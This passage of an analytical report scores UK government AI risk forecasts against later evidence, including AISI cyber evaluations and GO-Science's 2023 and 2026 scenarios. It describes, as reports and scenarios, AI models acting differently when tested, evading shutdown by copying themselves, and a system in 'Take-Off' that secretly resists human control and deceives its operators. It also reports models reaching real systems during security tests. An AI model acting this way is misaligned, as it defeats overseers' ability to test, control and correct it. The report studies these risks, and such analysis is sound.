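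Even by Anthropic's account, the hacking was not fully automated. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also claimed findings that turned out to be false, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to full automation. The figure of 80–90% is hard to interpret, since the remaining 10–20% included the decisions on which the rest depended. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone to check its account.

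AISI's tests gave similar results. In one simulated network, an attacker had to pass nine stages. By late 2025, models could increasingly complete the easiest of the first three stages, but they rarely completed the other two, even when AISI tested each stage separately.

### Crime, elections and weapons

The clearest increase in crime was in sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, discovered 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 2026), up from 13 in 2024 (Irish Examiner, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026). Realistic AI-made images and videos together rose by only 14%, to 8,029 (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026), which suggests that offenders moved from still images to video as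 the tools improved. The counts also depend on where the charity's analysts look, so they show the direction of change more reliably than its size.

AI's effect on fraud is harder to judge. Some cases are striking, such as the 2024 theft of about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup by criminals who imitated its executives on a video call. But UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted fraud losses of £1.17 billion in 2024, about the same as the year before, although the number of cases rose by 12%. These totals do not separate AI-assisted fraud from the rest, and banks were improving their defences at the same time.

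Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal with little technical skill had used Claude to develop and sell ransomware. This may contradict the malware forecast, depending on whether "novel" means a new program or a new kind of program. Officials did not define the word, and "less likely" is not a term on their scale.

The political risks appeared more slowly than officials had expected. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, but no evidence that they had changed the results. Arvind Narayanan, one of the discussion paper's reviewers, and Sayash Kapoor examined 78 uses of AI in elections that year. They concluded that half were not deceptive and that cheap fakes made without AI would often have worked just as well. Studies like these can rule out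 a large, visible effect more easily than a gradual loss of trust, which also concerned the government.

The forecast about synthetic media has some support. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI was writing about half of new English-language articles on the web. The estimate relied on detection software that makes mistakes, and it covered only articles, which are one part of online content. Graphite also found that search engines rarely showed the AI-written articles.

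On weapons, officials expected materials and equipment to remain hard to obtain, but thought the barrier of practical know-how was already falling. AISI's results support the second point. In its internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and by 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about failed experiments. Models do not supply materials, however. The man who blew up a Tesla outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT in his planning, but his attack was crude. The forecast about materials was also easy to get right, because supply chains remain "an impediment" as long as they slow attackers down at all.

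### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted vulnerabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

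Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 such runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Some tasks are also still too hard for the models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none in the top category. Even so, models can now do things they could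 not do in 2025. The NCSC published a response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the day of AISI's announcement.

Real attacks have changed less than the test results. In September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). By 24 November the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but it said that none of the weaknesses were new and that basic good practice would have prevented nearly all of the incidents, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). This is very close to the central judgement of 2023, as is the NCSC's expectation in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make attackers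 faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

Officials in 2023 had defined a threat as a risk involving "an actor with intent", which does not easily cover one group of later incidents. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means, as Martin reported. The models had instructions to attack something, but nobody intended them to reach those systems.

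Officials in 2023 also expected AI to improve digital defences, and it has. The government's trial of frontier models found hundreds of potential security issues in its networks, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The NCSC believes defenders will keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack, although one of its technology chiefs expects attackers to gain more in the short term. The NCSC also considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, the last year covered by the projections in its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026).

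### Scoring the forecasts

A standard way to score a forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters do best on average by giving their real opinion. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of either 10% or 50%.

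Four forecasts in the table have a probability and a fairly clear outcome by the end of 2025. If p is the middle of each range, the scores are 0.09 for the slowdown, 0.02 for open models, 0.09 for automated hacking and less than 0.001 for supply chains. The average is about 0.05.

That is a good score, but it is weak evidence of skill. All four forecasts were that existing conditions would continue, so anyone who confidently predicted no change would have scored even better. And if the two "unlikely" events each had a 30% chance and were independent, there was a 49% chance that neither would happen. It would take dozens of forecasts to find out whether events that officials call unlikely happen about three times in ten.

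For the same reason, one bad result would not have proved the officials wrong. If a stricter judge counted the 2025 espionage campaign as full automation, the hacking forecast would score 0.49 and the average would triple to 0.15. But events with a 30% chance still happen about three times in ten.

The deadline is also ambiguous. "By 2025" could mean before the year began or before it ended, and 18 months from publication is April 2025. The choice makes no difference to the hacking forecast, but it matters a great deal for abuse videos, because the Internet Watch Foundation found 13 in 2024 and thousands in 2025.

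The NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 now raises the same difficulty. The models needed no help to attack Zero Energy, a simulated hardened network, but whether this counts as such an attack is open to dispute because the simulation had no defenders. The NCSC could have avoided the dispute by defining such an attack in advance.

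## The Government Office for Science paper and its five scenarios for 2030

The security assessment looked only about 18 months ahead. The UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), an evidence review by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), includes five scenarios for the years to 2030. GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts for the review between April and September 2023. They included Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Michael Wooldridge, and Ben Brooks of Stability AI, who later complained about the government's interest in speculative risks.

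GO-Science defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine's ability to match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks. Experts' estimates for its arrival ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some expected it never to arrive. GO-Science did not claim that its sample was representative and gave the range only to show how uncertain experts were. Several people at the leading companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years (2028 to 2033). Surveys from 2011 to 2022 had given dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Some experts thought that more compute and data would be enough to reach AGI with existing designs, while others expected this approach to hit limits that only new designs could overcome.

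GO-Science warned that many who predicted imminent AGI had a commercial interest in it. Companies need to look powerful to attract investors, and GO-Science thought this was highly likely to influence what industry figures said, even in private. The warning applies to some of its own evidence, since seven of the experts it thanked worked at Google DeepMind. But ignoring industry experts would have been a mistake, because outside academics generally could not see inside the models. By June 2026 GO-Science thought that AI systems would likely come close to human-level performance in certain strategic fields within a few years.

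According to the Government Office for Science paper, focusing on AGI might be unproductive. A model that was far better than people at hacking and worse at most other things would not count as AGI but could still be very dangerous.

### Existential risk

GO-Science defined existential risk as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future frontier AI. That finding is easy to reach, because hardly any evidence could rule out a claim about systems that do not exist yet. GO-Science added that many experts thought the risk very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it.

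According to the summary, these experts consider the threat "highly unlikely". GO-Science's probability yardstick, printed at the end of the same paper, defines that phrase as 10–20%, which is extraordinarily high for the end of humanity. The main text has "very low likelihood" instead, so GO-Science was probably using the words in their everyday sense. The yardstick's "remote chance", 0–5%, would have been closer to that meaning.

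GO-Science agreed with the discussion paper that a system would first have to gain or be given control over things such as weapons or financial systems. It would also have to be able to manipulate them while defeating countermeasures, including attempts to switch it off. The harm could be indirect, for example if the system's actions set off a war.

The UK Government paper describes three pathways to catastrophe that researchers had proposed:

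- **Misalignment.** A self-improving system that can act in the physical world without supervision pursues its goals in a way that harms people, who cannot correct it or switch it off.
- **Single point of failure.** One company gains a technical lead and exploits it until its model controls several key systems, or is the basis for the models that do. These systems then fail in unexpected ways.
- **Overreliance.** People come to depend irreversibly on AI they don't fully understand, much as in the discussion paper's gradual loss of control.

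Experts named five capabilities that could make an existential threat more likely: autonomy, the ability to evade shutdown or oversight (for instance, by a model copying itself elsewhere), cooperation with other capable AI systems, self-improvement, and situational awareness, which might lead a model to behave differently in use than in training. These capabilities matter most for misalignment. A society could come to depend on a system that had few of them, so testing models for dangerous capabilities would give little warning of overreliance. To spot it, governments would also need to know which organisations used which models, and for what.

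Experts disagreed about whether such capabilities would appear only if people designed them or could emerge unplanned. GO-Science pointed out that traditional prohibitions are less suited to capabilities that emerge. A law can more easily forbid developers to build a capability deliberately than to produce one by accident.

They also disagreed about whether developers could build a reliable off switch. Besides technical safeguards, GO-Science listed three non-technical measures governments could take: requiring developers to report the training of large models, requiring safety assessments that cover matters such as containment and shutdown, and demanding enough transparency, from development through to use, for others to step in when necessary. GO-Science did not recommend any of these, because it was not writing policy. At least the first two would need the power to compel developers, but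 the next day Sunak declined to rush into regulation.

The paper partly supported the summit's critics in the dispute over present and future harms. GO-Science thought that working on today's risks would be good preparation for some later ones, and that neglecting clear risks in favour of unpredictable ones would be inefficient.

### How GO-Science built the scenarios

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method in full. The team began with 27 important but hard-to-predict factors, such as chip supply and the level of global conflict. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It then described two extreme outcomes for each. For capability, these were AI that only responded to requests under human oversight and an early AGI that set its own goals and improved itself.

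Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2^5 = 32 combinations. The team compared each outcome with every outcome of the other uncertainties, 40 pairs in all, and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Ruling out one pair removes eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still turn out in 2^3 ways. Experts voted to choose the final five from the 13 combinations that remained.

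The experts wanted a diverse and interesting set of scenarios, so the five are not necessarily the most probable. In the workshops, for example, experts had thought highly capable AI fitted best with tight control by big companies, but in one of the chosen scenarios open-source developers release the most capable systems. The team then wrote a narrative for each scenario and scored it from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for access means many people can obtain and adapt the best models.

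| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Access | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI disrupts the workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| AI disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source developers combine simpler systems into powerful agents, which criminals and terrorists soon exploit. In "AI disrupts the workforce", big companies sell reliable but fairly narrow systems that put many people out of work. In the "Wild West", there are many moderately capable systems from many countries, and more fraud than the authorities can handle.

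GO-Science left new UK government policy out of all five scenarios so that officials could test a proposal against a future without it. Most of the experts also thought that policy was necessary to deal with the risks, so GO-Science wrote no scenario that was largely benign. It described the possible benefits of AI separately, before the narratives. The scenarios help officials compare interventions, but they cannot help them find out whether they need to intervene, because the scenarios already assume that they do.

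### A knife edge and a disappointment

In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a large company says shortly before 2030 that it has built an AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks, sets its own sub-goals and controls robots. It may also be able to improve itself. The company keeps the model's weights private but sells access at a price most people can afford. Until then AI has been a success, with personal assistants, medical advances and, at some firms, a shorter working week.

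The system passes all the agreed safety checks, but evaluators cannot test every possible use, and they suspect that it may behave well because it detects that they are testing it. After a pass, the odds that a system is safe equal the earlier odds multiplied by P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe). If safe systems always pass, and unsafe ones always detect the test and pass too, the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged. If half of all unsafe systems failed the test, a pass would double the odds.

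The system's usefulness adds to the danger because a society that depends on it will struggle to switch it off. GO-Science concluded that developers should design ways to recall and contain a model well before anyone needs them. The safety score of 4 is generous for a world where evaluators have little confidence that they can detect deception. Some experts thought this scenario implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to plan for.

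In the "AI disappoints" scenario, models keep making factual errors and failing at tasks with several steps, partly because good training data is scarce. In 2025 investors pull out, causing a brief financial crisis, and later turn to fusion energy and quantum computing. With less money, researchers cannot fix problems that many of them consider fixable. The slow pace gives safety researchers time for breakthroughs and makes international agreement easier. Regulators face an unusual difficulty because companies stop calling their products AI for fear of putting customers off.

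The access score of 1 means that big companies control the technology, which doesn't fit well with a scenario in which open-source developers catch up with them. The workshop experts had also thought that slow progress would favour open access. Many start-ups do fail in the crash and the market consolidates around big firms, which supports a low score, but a 2 or 3 would have matched the text better.

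### What the public put first

GO-Science also commissioned the research company Thinks to ask members of the public about these futures. Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, and each attended one workshop in person and another online. The participants discussed the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints such as regulation. They agreed that safety came first, and saw constraints mainly as a way to achieve it. They wanted AI to be capable enough to be useful, especially in medicine, but never at the expense of safety. Their main worries included mass unemployment, crime and an unfair distribution of the gains.

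Thirty-two people cannot represent the country, and GO-Science acknowledged that the exercise was smaller and faster than it would have liked. The scenarios also emphasised risks by design, although participants had expressed more concern than excitement before seeing them. The result is still a useful sign of what people say when they have time to think, but almost anyone asked to rank "safety" will rank it highly, and it would have been harder for participants to say how much medical progress they would give up for it.

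### The new scenarios of 2026

In October 2023 GO-Science said it would publish the full scenarios report "shortly". The report is dated January 2024 but did not come out until April 2025, the year in which GO-Science had placed each scenario's imagined "turning points".

Fourteen months later, GO-Science worked with the AI Security Institute and the technology department to replace the set with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which uses the same method with six critical uncertainties. Labour displacement is now separate from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. "Safety" has become "security", as it did in the institute's name. GO-Science said the new titles were clearer, but the content changed too. The 2026 security scale covers control, unintended behaviour, whether people can understand a system's reasoning, and malicious use, but it does not mention biased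 decisions, which the 2023 safety scale covered.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

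Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". The main difference between them is that open models nearly catch up in "Open Frontier" and cause more harm. Progress continues in "Augmented Growth", where AI mostly helps workers and the economy booms. It also continues in "Transformation Economy", but there AI replaces many workers and most of the profits go abroad.

GO-Science added "Augmented Growth", the most hopeful of the five scenarios, to give a more balanced picture. GO-Science says the scenarios leave out UK policy, but this one seems to include a British policy because it depends on safety standards agreed by allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs.

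In "Take-Off", AI automates AI research and soon outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading system has acquired a hidden goal of resisting human control, and it deceives its operators. They dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China, and they give the system control of critical systems. The scenario combines all three pathways of 2023, since the system is misaligned, power is concentrated in one American partnership, and people approve recommendations they barely understand. GO-Science had treated superintelligence as a "wildcard", possible but not likely by 2030, but something close to it is now one of the five main scenarios.

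One key finding is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". Logically, this goes little further than the 2023 statement, since both present such harm only as a possibility. But the new finding omits the doubts of many experts and makes avoiding harm depend on government action.

### Which assumptions failed

The scenarios failed most clearly at the low end of the capability scale. In 2023 a score of 1 meant a system that only answered requests, but in 2026 it means one that automates many digital tasks. GO-Science expects even that system to be substantially more capable than the AI of 2026. The "AI disappoints" scenario is therefore out of date. The investment crash it described did not happen either; outside funding for AI companies instead more than tripled in 2025.

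In 2023, GO-Science also cited an estimate that demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by 2026. It now says public text may run out before 2030, and that other kinds of data may be enough to sustain progress. Its 2023 list of likely leaders named only American companies and the British-based Google DeepMind, but the new list includes the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

Late 2026 has features of all five scenarios. It is closest to "Advanced AI on a knife edge", because a few companies keep the strongest models closed, hundreds of millions of people use them, and some models have detected when the AI Security Institute was testing them. As in the "Wild West" scenario, there are cloned voices, AI-assisted crime and advanced models from authoritarian states, but the scenario's models were much weaker than today's. "Unpredictable advanced AI" described agents that hijacked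 computers while pursuing a goal. In the summer of 2026, models reached real systems during security tests, but they came from big companies, whereas the scenario's agents came from a loose community of open-source developers.

"AI disrupts the workforce" was right about economic rivalry between countries, but developers made their leading systems more general, not narrower as the scenario described. Even "AI disappoints" was right that many businesses would struggle to use AI. GO-Science reports that only about one in four firms uses it.

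The new scenarios may date just as quickly. GO-Science cites METR's finding that the length of software task a model completes half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That 180-fold increase means a doubling about every three months, although elsewhere the same report gives a doubling time of seven months. Models would reach month-long tasks, about 167 working hours, in early 2027 at the faster rate or spring 2028 at the slower one. The middle scenarios, in which progress "continues", place that milestone in 2029 or 2030. GO-Science rightly warns against extrapolating from a single benchmark, but these scenarios look slow for software.

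### Scenarios without probabilities

GO-Science gives no probabilities for its scenarios and says that the real future will contain elements of each. An obvious objection is that the scenarios cannot be wrong, because they include one in which AI stagnates and another in which it takes off. The security assessment put probabilities on many of its forecasts, so readers could at least score some of them.

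GO-Science replies that scenarios are tools for testing policies, and that no amount of data or calculation can remove this kind of uncertainty. This is a good defence of policies that help in every future, such as teaching people to use AI safely, which GO-Science says would be useful in all the 2023 scenarios. If a policy's benefits exceed its costs in every scenario, ministers can adopt it without knowing which scenario is most likely.

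The value of other policies depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a system for recalling dangerous models costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage in the knife edge scenario, but none in the others. It is worth buying if the chance of that scenario is above 10/200, or 5%. Stress-testing can show that the system would work in that scenario, but someone still has to judge whether the chance is above 5%.

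Whatever their probabilities, scenarios can also fail by contradicting themselves or by covering too narrow a range, as these would if AI developed in a way that none of the five resembled. The range of the 2023 set was good at the top but poor at the bottom, which actual AI development overtook in less than three years.

People who use the scenarios end up judging how likely they are anyway. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set to test its own policies, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". Leaving out both slow scenarios makes sense only if they are unlikely or would change little for the health service. If the department had stated how likely it thought they were, other officials could have challenged its estimate.
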